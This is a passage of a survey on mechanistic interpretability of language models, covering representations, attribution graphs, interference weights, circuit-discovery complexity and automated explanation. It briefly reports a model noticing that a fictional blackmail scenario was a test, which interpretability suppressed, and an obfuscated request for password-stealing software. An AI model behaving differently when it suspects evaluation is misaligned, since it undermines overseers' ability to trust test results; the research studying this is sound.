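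Researchers may also see curves that the model doesn't use, because a smooth curve can be drawn through any seven points, including the seven weekdays. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the model uses the parts of the circle between the weekdays, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation steadily around the circle in layer 2, the model's behaviour changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. Earlier researchers had seen smooth changes, but they had intervened in a late layer, close to the output.

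Neither time of day nor uncertainty between two days accounted for the positions between neighbouring days on the circle. Clock times shifted activations around the circle by at most 6.3°, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a push of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days moved activations towards the centre of the circle, but they stayed lined up with one of the two days.

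So the weekday circle looks more like seven separate states arranged in a circle. Gupta and colleagues limit this conclusion to weekdays, which are discrete, and leave colour and other continuous concepts for later work. Character counts are a better case for curves, since they take 150 closely spaced values and the heads depend on the distance between two counts.

### Words paired with their positions

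Adding directions together can lose the order of words. If "house" is (1, 2) and "boat" is (3, 1), then "house boat" and "boat house" both add up to (4, 3), although a houseboat and a boathouse are different.

Tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987, solve this by giving positions vectors too. The items are called fillers and the positions roles. Let the role "first" be (1, 1) and the role "second" be (1, −1). To pair a filler with a role, multiply every number in one by every number in the other, which gives a small table. Adding the tables for the two words gives

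$$\text{house boat} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$\text{boat house} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The results now differ, and the words are easy to recover. Multiplying the first table by the role (1, 1) gives (2, 4), and halving that gives (1, 2), which is "house".

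A dictionary could instead have a separate entry for every pairing of a word and a position, such as "house in first place". With 10,000 words and 20 positions, it would need 200,000 unrelated entries, whereas the products need only 10,020 vectors.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, (2026) tested whether ordinary networks use tensor products without being designed to. They trained a tensor product formula to approximate a network's internal vectors, replaced the vectors with these approximations and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. The formula also includes a linear transformation, because a network may stretch or rotate the whole arrangement.

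The first experiments used small networks that reverse lists of letters. A formula that gave each letter a role based on its distance from both ends of the list reproduced the right output at least 99.98 percent of the time. A formula that gave every letter the same role, and so ignored order, did very badly.

The largest test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python code and English grammar. The researchers replaced the model's vectors in every layer for all of the input except fixed template text. With roles designed for each task, average accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points.

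They also edited single pairings. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the product for "polite" describing the object and added the one for "polite" describing the subject. The model then behaved as if the economists had been polite. In −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 98 percent of the time. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90 percent. Moving a word to a new role usually also required changing the vectors of many other tokens, so information about structure seems to be spread across the sentence.

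McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairings while fitting the formula, because a formula with enough freedom might fit each pairing separately and be accurate even if the model did not build pairings from shared parts. If pairings were unrelated, the formula could do no better than chance at placing words in positions where they had not appeared during fitting. With three such words, it would be right one time in six. It did much better than chance on all of the six GPT-OSS tasks except arithmetic. This is the paper's best evidence for products, because a list of separate directions gives no way to predict a new pairing.

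However, the researchers had to supply the roles. A rich set of roles can also imitate a simpler one, so success doesn't show exactly which roles the network uses. The GPT-OSS analysis alone took more than 3,000 hours on high-end chips for six narrow tasks whose structure people already understood. McCoy and colleagues hope to find roles automatically, which they would need to do before applying the method to text in general.

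### Variables in an algorithm

Another approach starts from an algorithm and looks for its variables in the network. In the theory of causal abstraction, an algorithm explains a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Geiger's example, swapping an intermediate sum between two additions, is one such test.

Suppose a network receives two pairs of items, left and right, and should output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. For the input A, A, B, C, only the left pair matches, so the answer is "no". For D, E, F, F, the left pair doesn't match. If the network stores the result of the left comparison as a variable, replacing its value in the first run with its value from the second should change the answer to "yes", because now neither pair is treated as matching. Interchange intervention accuracy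 is the share of such swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Knowing what to swap is hard because a variable may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues developed, learns a rotation of a layer's activations that puts the variable into a few coordinates. For example, suppose two neurons store a variable as their sum. Their activations are 3 and 1 in the first run, and 5 and 5 in the second. The analyst replaces the first run's sum of 4 with the second run's 10, keeps the first run's difference of 2, and gets new activations of 6 and 4. The search looks for the rotation for which swaps like this most often produce the right answer.

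In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied a version of the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to determine whether a price lay between two limits. The model's behaviour matched an algorithm with two true-or-false variables, one for each limit. This showed the method can work on a fairly large model, but the study covered one simple task, and the researchers had to propose the algorithm themselves.

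### When the alignment does the work

A rotation can only find variables that the network stores along straight directions, and some concepts may lie on curves. More flexible alignments could find these, but too much flexibility makes the test meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, with no limit on the alignment, any algorithm that does a task matches any network that does it. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can still lead to any output. A flexible enough alignment can then read the whole input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer and choose new activations that make the network give it.

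Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. They used sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the model should predict "Juana". Their algorithm had one variable, for the order in which the names appear. They used a small neural network as the alignment and got almost perfect scores on Pythia models of four sizes, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task.

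Even with stricter limits, more than one explanation may pass. A network that adds three numbers might start by adding the first two or the last two, and if its activations contain both partial sums, an analyst could find support for either order. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that many algorithms can match the same network. They listed every candidate explanation for some very small networks that compute logical functions, and found different circuits that each reproduced the behaviour, as well as different interpretations of the same circuit.

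Suppose two neurons both detect Italy, and the model outputs "Italian" if either is active. A circuit through either neuron alone is perfectly faithful. A completeness score like the one for Llama's circuits would reveal the duplicate, but it wouldn't show which of two algorithms is right when both use exactly the same neurons.

One reply is to allow only linear alignments. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear alignments improved roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible ones scored almost perfectly throughout training. This makes the linear results look more informative, but the researchers couldn't give a formal reason to prefer linear alignments. These alignments sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task. The restriction also assumes that networks store information linearly.

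Testing on new material is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible alignment failed. For the same reason, the edits to unseen pairings in GPT-OSS's formula and the "@@" trick in Haiku are more convincing than a high score on familiar data. Random networks are also a useful control, since an alignment that works on them can't reflect something the model learned.

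Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should say which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, if the topic and sentiment of the test sentences always change together, no analysis of those sentences can show which of the two a unit in a language model represents. Adding sentences in which only one of them changes might settle it. Better experiments can therefore remove some ambiguity without a new kind of unit.

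### Whether there is one right unit

Many researchers respond to these results by giving up the idea of a single correct unit. Mueller and colleagues recommend choosing units according to the goals of a study, though they also want new units beyond straight directions. For example, a researcher who asks whether a model refused a request because it was toxic, or only because it mentioned a particular group, needs variables for toxicity and for the group. Removing the behaviour may require knowing which neurons carry those variables.

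Hu and colleagues add that a promising result at one level doesn't show that the explanation belongs at that level. In the prefrontal cortex, scientists could still read task variables from population activity after excluding the neurons that individually responded to those variables. A study of only the selective neurons would have missed this. But studying only the population can also be a mistake, since intervening on single units in artificial networks sometimes changes behaviour in the way expected from their labels.

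Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a less relativist view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model has a well-defined answer. Several units could still be good under this view, because two explanations can both fit, but not every choice of unit is equally good.

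The counting study supports this middle position, because even one short computation in one model was easiest to explain with two kinds of unit. Gurnee and colleagues accurately described the same count with ten features and with one curve, but the curve made the comparison with the line width much easier to understand. For operations involving meaning, such as predicting that the next word is "aluminum", the researchers had no such shape and relied on dictionary features.

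The first diagnosis is therefore right that a better unit can make an explanation much shorter, but these results give little reason to expect one unit to do so everywhere. They also don't ease the scaling problem described in the second diagnosis. Researchers have mostly found curves, roles and variables by studying one task closely, often with a guess about what the model needed to keep track of. That is very hard to repeat for everything a large model does. It also can't provide the complete list of parts that Elhage and colleagues wanted for ruling out deception, because searching for variables that someone has thought of can't rule out others that nobody has.

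## Tracing whole computations through a large model

Even a complete and accurate list of a model's units would not explain how it computes an answer, because two units can look alike and do different things. In a May 2026 update, Anthropic gives the example of a model that answers "green" when asked the colour of grass. Two of the features active on that prompt seem to represent green, since they respond to similar passages and raise the scores of similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

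The difference lies in which later features each one feeds. The feature that mattered leads to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other leads to features for the hexadecimal colour codes that programmers use. Suppressing this second feature did change the answer when the model was asked for the code for green.

The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, only one feature could change the model's answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that most activated each feature. Adding the connected later features improved the score to 0.381, which was still poor.

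### From GPT-2 to Chinchilla

Researchers first traced connections in language models by hand. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues explained how a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In their circuit, some attention heads detect that John appears twice, and others copy the remaining name, Mary. Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with a procedure that removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the behaviour barely changes.

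Later methods used gradients to estimate the effects of many removals at once, instead of running the model separately for each one. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues argued that existing methods were either inefficient or inaccurate, and chose which connections to keep by solving a single optimisation problem. These methods find the parts that matter for a task, but someone still has to work out what those parts represent.

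In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried circuit analysis on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as the GPT-2 model. They studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the right answer to its letter. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68 percent of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version did so 26 percent of the time, about as often as chance.

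One run of the model was enough to measure each part's direct contribution to the output scores. Of Chinchilla's 5,200 heads and feed-forward layers, 45 supplied 80 percent of the positive contributions to the correct letter. Copying the outputs of these 45 from one question into another recovered most of the model's accuracy on the first question. The most interesting of the 45 were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it.

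Lieberum and colleagues had less success working out how these heads recognise the right letter. They compressed the heads' queries and keys into three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that these dimensions encode an item's place in a list. The results were consistent with this guess when they changed the punctuation. But when they used random letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads seem to use both list position and something specific to the letters A to D.

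The tools for locating a circuit also worked on a much larger model, but saying what the circuit's parts mean was difficult. The search was easy partly because Lieberum and colleagues treated each feed-forward layer as one large unit. They suggested that future work look at neurons or groups of neurons instead.

### A replacement for the feed-forward layers

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits made of much smaller parts, the features of a trained dictionary. With ordinary sparse autoencoders, the connections between features are hard to calculate because a nonlinear feed-forward layer lies between one set of features and the next. Transcoders avoid this problem because they approximate the layer itself, so their features replace its neurons.

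Anthropic used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and every later one. If $a^k$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $k$, the predicted output of feed-forward layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

Training minimises the squared error of these predictions, summed over the layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, had 30 million features, with about 235 of them active on each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent.

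Replacing the output of every feed-forward layer with the transcoder's predictions produces a "replacement model". Ameisen and colleagues tested such models on prompts where the original model was right but not very confident. The best one for a smaller 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on half of these prompts. That is far from good enough to explain individual answers, and errors in early layers can grow in later ones.

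The researchers therefore make two corrections for each prompt they study. At every layer and token, they add a fixed error term equal to the difference between the original output and the transcoder's prediction. They also hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors constant at their values from the original model's run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence for the explanation, because the error terms would make even a useless transcoder match.

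What the corrections do provide is a model in which each feature's input is a plain sum. A feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

to a later feature $t$, where the weight $w_{s \to t}$ covers every route between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. An attribution graph has a node for each active feature, prompt token, error term and likely output, and an arrow for each contribution. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows.

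### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, applies the method to Haiku. Its introductory example is the question that Arora and colleagues later traced through Llama's neurons. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the link between the two cities, or identified Texas as the state first and then its capital.

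The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas feed features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" feed others that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together feed a group of features for saying "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

To prune such a graph, the researchers convert the inputs to each node into shares that add up to 1. They then multiply the shares along each path from a node to the output and add the results to get the node's influence. In an invented example, the output "Austin" gets 70 percent of its input from "say Austin", 20 percent directly from "Texas" and 10 percent from error terms. "Say Austin" in turn gets 60 percent from "Texas", 30 percent from "say a capital" and 10 percent from error terms. The influence of "Texas" on the answer is then 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.62. The researchers keep the most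 influential nodes, enough to account for about 80 percent of the total influence, and then drop the weak arrows between them.

The same arithmetic shows how error terms add up. If "Texas" gets a fifth of its input from error terms and "say a capital" gets none, error terms account for 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.62 × 0.20 = 0.29 of the influence on the answer. The other 71 percent leads back to the prompt, although no node gets more than a fifth of its input from errors. Ameisen and colleagues call this percentage the replacement score. In one of their example graphs it was 61 percent, compared with 37 percent for a graph built from a separate transcoder at each layer.

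Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of arrows about 500-fold. That can still leave hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram of the groups.

This explanation describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" group, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

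The California swap is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce Sacramento. The other results need more careful interpretation. Setting features to zero often had too little effect, so the researchers had to push them to negative multiples of their usual activations. Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments is also automatic. With attention held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the same weights that produced the arrow between them, so only the effects further along, especially the change in the answer, test the graph.

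### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew their published cases from that quarter, and even in those cases they describe only a small fraction of what the model does. They warn that a safety audit using this method would very likely miss important computations.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured faithfulness across 20 prompts and found that the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. They then made the same change to the activations of both the original model and the corrected replacement. One layer later, the two models' responses were still fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged sharply over the following layers. Larger transcoders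 reconstructed the original model's outputs better, but they matched the direction of its response slightly less well and the size much less well.

Cross-layer features may be part of the reason. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph of the research model built from single-layer transcoders contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced all seven with features in layer 1. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but it omits a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features seem to reinforce each other. The sparsity penalty could encourage such omissions, because one feature that writes to many layers incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of active features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a February 2026 post listed on GreaterWrong, makes this objection in its title.

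The method fails on some prompts because the transcoder lacks the right features. In one case, Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that was disguised with scrambled letters and odd capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what triggered the refusal. In other cases, the features were too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had even more specific features.

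A graph of active features also leaves out features whose inactivity matters. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are on by default but suppressed by familiar names. To explain why the model confidently invents an answer, an analyst needs to know why those features are off, but they don't appear in the graph.

### Attention and later extensions

Freezing the attention patterns causes the most basic failures. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier word "Sally" but omits the interesting part, which is why an attention head attended to that word. Researchers had explained this behaviour in tiny attention-only models years earlier. The graph fails in the same way on multiple-choice questions. When asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku picks option B, and the graph shows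 only that it copied the letter from the right place. Lieberum and colleagues had already explained, at least partly, how Chinchilla makes this kind of choice.

In principle, features can explain attention too. A head's attention score is a product of two residual streams, one at each token. If each stream is a sum of features with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, the score is

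$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; d_i^{\top} M\, d_j$$

where the matrix $M$ combines the head's query and key weights. Each term says how much one pair of features raises or lowers attention. With 235 active features at each token, there are about 55,000 such pairs for every head and every pair of tokens. The line-break study by Gurnee and colleagues showed how much this kind of analysis can explain, but they worked on a few heads and one task. Heads may also share a job, in which case looking at them one at a time could mislead.

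Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a case where an earlier study had already explained the neurons. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should complete the date with a number above 11. The earlier study had found neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of years before it. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, which matched the model's next token 59 percent of the time.

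The replication partly succeeded. Many of the influential features responded to larger numbers in a sequence, and some unexpectedly represented whether a number was odd or even. But their effects differed from the neurons' effects. One of the strongest features mainly promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 after 90. Another worked only for starting years between 6 and 14. Goodfire chose the features from a graph for the single year 1711, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the two accounts describe the same computation using parts that behave differently, and someone who read only the transcoder's graph would not have found the neurons' simpler rule.

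### One prompt or every input

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt. Its error terms and attention patterns come from that prompt, and another question about state capitals may involve different features. A program's source code, by contrast, covers every input. The closest equivalent in a network would be a table of fixed weights between its features, which Ameisen and colleagues call virtual weights. The virtual weight from one feature to another is the dot product of the vector the first adds to the residual stream and the vector used to detect the second there.

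These weights exist for every pair of features, including unrelated pairs. In the pentagon network, for example, each of the five features should affect only its own output, but the overlapping directions create 20 other connections, which researchers call interference weights. Most of the weights between features in this network are therefore interference weights, even though we know the features perfectly.

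Ameisen and colleagues saw the same thing in their 18-layer model. The strongest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game mostly connected it to features with no clear relation to games. The list made more sense after they multiplied each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. Anthropic later used this measure to find the connections of the two green features. However, the measure misses cases where one feature keeps another off, since the two are never active together.

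Restricting the domain works better. For additions of two numbers below 100, the researchers kept only the features that such problems activate, and most of the remaining connections were readable. Features for pairs of numbers ending in 6 and 9 feed features for sums ending in 5, while a parallel path estimates the rough size of the sum. But there are only 10,000 such prompts, few enough for the researchers to check every one.

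### Interference in a one-layer transformer

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an August 2026 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, measured how much interference a trained language model contains. Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic rewrote a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores, which produced about 331 million virtual weights.

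With a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, the model has about 16.8 million connections from input tokens to output scores, one for each pair of input and output tokens. All of them pass through a residual stream of 256 dimensions, so only about 2.1 million numbers determine them. Training therefore can't adjust one connection without changing others, which is where the extra weights come from.

In one result, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. When the model reads "ACETYLCHOLIN", which ends in the token "IN", it still correctly predicts "E" because other paths outweigh this one. This result doesn't depend on how well the transcoder works, since tokens and output scores are units that nobody disputes.

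To sort useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues gave each weight two measures. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad. For a weight that adds the amounts $a$ to the output scores, they estimate it as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

where $p$ holds the model's probabilities for the next token and the average runs over the training text. Suppose one weight adds 2 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.0001, and another adds 0.5 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.5. Their effectiveness on that prediction is about 0.0002 and 0.03. The smaller weight matters about 150 times as much, because the larger one promotes a token that the other paths have already ruled out.

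A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove it. Removing a harmful weight improves the model's predictions. Helpfulness is the more direct test of whether a connection belongs to the model's useful circuitry, but it takes so much computation that they could measure it only for samples of the weights, even in this tiny model.

A weight's size was a poor guide to how effective it was and to whether it was helpful or harmful. The "utions" weight was harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from the same token. Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness put "T" first and "E" second, and both make sense. The great majority of the most effective weights in the model were helpful, while the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

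Much of the interference was easy to remove. Deleting the least effective 70 percent of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and deleting 85 percent raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15 percent still included about 50 million of the 331 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When only 1 percent of the weights were kept, roughly the original number of parameters, the model was much worse.

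A better measure of importance probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample, nearly half the weights were helpful on average, and tens of percent were helpful even by a stricter statistical standard. By a more generous calculation, about 2.4 percent of the weights, or 8 million, account for 90 percent of the total helpfulness. That is still a lot of weights for a one-layer model, and removing many at once could do more damage than the sum of their individual effects suggests.

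Turner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a better basis, a different set of units in which most connections really would be useless. For instance, a single unit for "tokens that end a word" might replace thousands of separate connections with one. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, because their transcoder was imperfect and a model this small may have to compress its computation unusually heavily.

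### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Even with good units and clean connections, researchers still have to find the circuit. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many natural versions of this problem are intractable in the worst case, meaning that no known method can solve every instance in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

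One such problem is deciding whether a circuit of at most a given size reproduces the network's output on a single input. This is NP-complete, like many scheduling and routing problems. Requiring the circuit to work on every possible input makes the problem even harder. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is also intractable. Keeping the network shallow doesn't generally make these problems tractable, and most remain intractable even if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

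*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy example to show how a simple search can go wrong. A network takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and has six parts. The first outputs $x_2$, the second and third each output $x_1$, the fourth and fifth each output 1 if the two bits differ, and the sixth always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of the parts do. The second and third cancel out, as do the fourth and fifth, so the network's output is always $x_2$.

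The first part alone is therefore a perfect circuit. But a search that removes one part at a time can remove only the sixth, because removing any other part breaks a cancelling pair or removes the answer itself. The search stops with five parts, although one is enough. The second and fourth parts together also give the right answer, so this is another case where several circuits fit the same behaviour.

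Other problems are tractable. Adolfi and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a circuit that works on a given input, together with at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. The circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons. They think Conmy and colleagues' automated search finds circuits of this kind, which would explain why it often finds a useful circuit but not the smallest one. Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another are also easy to find.

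These theorems concern the hardest possible networks, and they leave open whether anyone can explain a large language model. A trained network may have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. The proofs cover only networks made entirely of feed-forward layers, with neurons as units. Most explanations don't need the smallest circuit. Engineers also routinely solve large instances of NP-complete problems with good software, and this may also work for circuits that have to be right only on particular inputs. The results are a reason to doubt any claim that an automated method can find the smallest circuit for every behaviour.

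They also help explain why circuits that pass a test on sample inputs can fail on other inputs. Hadad and colleagues used software that can prove a property for a whole continuous range of inputs, and found that tiny changes to an image could break circuits that earlier methods had selected from samples. Their own circuits are proven to match the network throughout the range. They have done this only for small changes to the inputs, in image networks of the kind used to test such software.

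### Which obstacles would remain at any scale

Some of the gaps in these explanations would shrink with more compute. As Anthropic's transcoders grew, the replacement model matched the original more often and error terms took up less of the graph. The compute needed is modest by the field's standards. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 3,800 hours on one H100 chip, or 20 days on a machine with eight. The great deal of human effort needed to read the graphs is also a problem of scale.

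The units cause more of the trouble, however. Moving from single-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the graphs more than adding features did, and adding features brought diminishing returns. Larger transcoders also had more specific features, and their responses to changes were less like the original model's. Both problems get worse with a bigger dictionary, which is a sign that the unit is wrong. The original graphs also had no unit to explain why an attention head attends where it does.

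Interference arises because the network itself passes a very large number of signals through a much smaller residual stream, so switching from features to neurons does not avoid it. Llama 3.1 8B has more than 100 neurons for every dimension of its residual stream, and most pairs of neurons will have some weight between them whether or not the model uses it. Turner and colleagues expect the same of VPD's parameter components. The problem gets worse with size. Even if all 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder were labelled correctly, we would still not know which of the connections between them the model uses.

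## Having machines write and check the explanations

Labelling millions of units is too much work to do by hand. If an analyst needs ten minutes to read the passages that activate a unit and write a description, describing all of Qwen3-32B's neuron poles, of which there are about 3.3 million, would take 550,000 hours, or 275 years of full-time work. At $50 an hour, it would cost $27.5 million. A single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet might need a billion dictionary entries, which would take about 83,000 years to describe at the same rate.

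A language model can do this much more cheaply. If it uses 5,000 tokens per unit, including a simple check, and a million tokens cost $1, each description costs half a cent. The total is $16,500 for the poles and $5 million for the billion entries. An agent that runs its own experiments might use 200,000 tokens per unit, which raises the totals to $660,000 and $200 million. These token counts and prices are assumptions, but even if they are ten times too low, machines are still cheaper than people.

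### Explain, simulate, score

Later work on automated description followed the method of OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2. The researchers gave GPT-4 short passages that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation at each token marked on a scale from 0 to 10, and GPT-4 wrote a phrase describing what the neuron responded to. In a separate step, they gave GPT-4 only that phrase and some passages, and it predicted the activation at every token. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

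Suppose the invented neuron for Italian cities also responds to a chess opening. Over five tokens its activations are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 8, with the 10 on "Turin" and the 8 on the name of the opening. A simulator given only the label "Italian cities" predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.72, which looks respectable, although the label fits only one of the two tokens that activated the neuron. If the passage hadn't mentioned chess and the last activation had been 0, the correlation would have been 1.

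Only about 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons had explanations that scored 0.8 or more. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations based on how the neurons responded to them.

Later projects changed each of these steps. In 2024 Transluce trained a small model to write several candidate descriptions of each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, used another trained model to simulate the neuron from each description, and kept the best one. Li and colleagues trained models to describe dictionary features and the effects of interventions. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that Li's team found models explain their own computations better than other models do. Goodfire's agents changed the process most, in 2026, by running experiments on each neuron, and their descriptions reached 95 percent accuracy in the easier detection test.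 Results have improved greatly since 2023, but the models, the units and the tests all changed too, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement comes from better describers.

### What a high score misses

In *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Geiger compares training dictionaries on observed activations alone to doing science without experiments. The same criticism applies to the labels, because most pipelines base them only on examples that activate the unit.

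Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give a good example from a Claude dictionary. One feature's strongest passages concerned neutron capture, a conference on graph algorithms and the Hubble constant. Someone reading them might label the feature "technical exposition". But the words most associated with its direction, according to the Jacobian lens (described below), included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The model apparently treated the passages as made up. When the researchers suppressed the feature during a fictional blackmail scenario, the number of runs in which the model remarked that the scenario was a test fell from 28 out of 50 to 10.

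The obvious label would probably have done well in a detection test against random text. Such mistakes may help explain why even GPT-4's most confident explanations of GPT-2 neurons did badly in causal tests.

Machines can also run causal checks. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) had software fill in a structured record for every filter in a small image classifier. Amplifying the eight filters that the records linked most closely to a class switched the prediction to that class in 76 percent of trials, compared with 7 percent for random filters. Zeroing such filters lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points, compared with 4 for random ones. However, this classifier has only ten possible answers, so it is easy to say what each filter should do. For a neuron in a language model, someone first has to work out which change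 in the text would count as success.

### Asking a second model

Another approach, which doesn't require a list of units, is to train a language model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations. A user can ask what the other model is planning, for instance, without first finding a neuron or feature for plans.

Karvonen and colleagues built their oracles by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the second layer, they add an activation vector $v$ from the original model to the placeholder's own vector $h$:

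$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as $h$, so activations from different layers are added at a similar strength. The oracle then answers in ordinary text.

The training data had about a million examples. Some asked about the instructions a model had been given, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment was positive. For the largest part, the oracle had to predict words just before or after the activations it received, which needs no human labels. Training took 10 hours on one H100 chip for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on an H200 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

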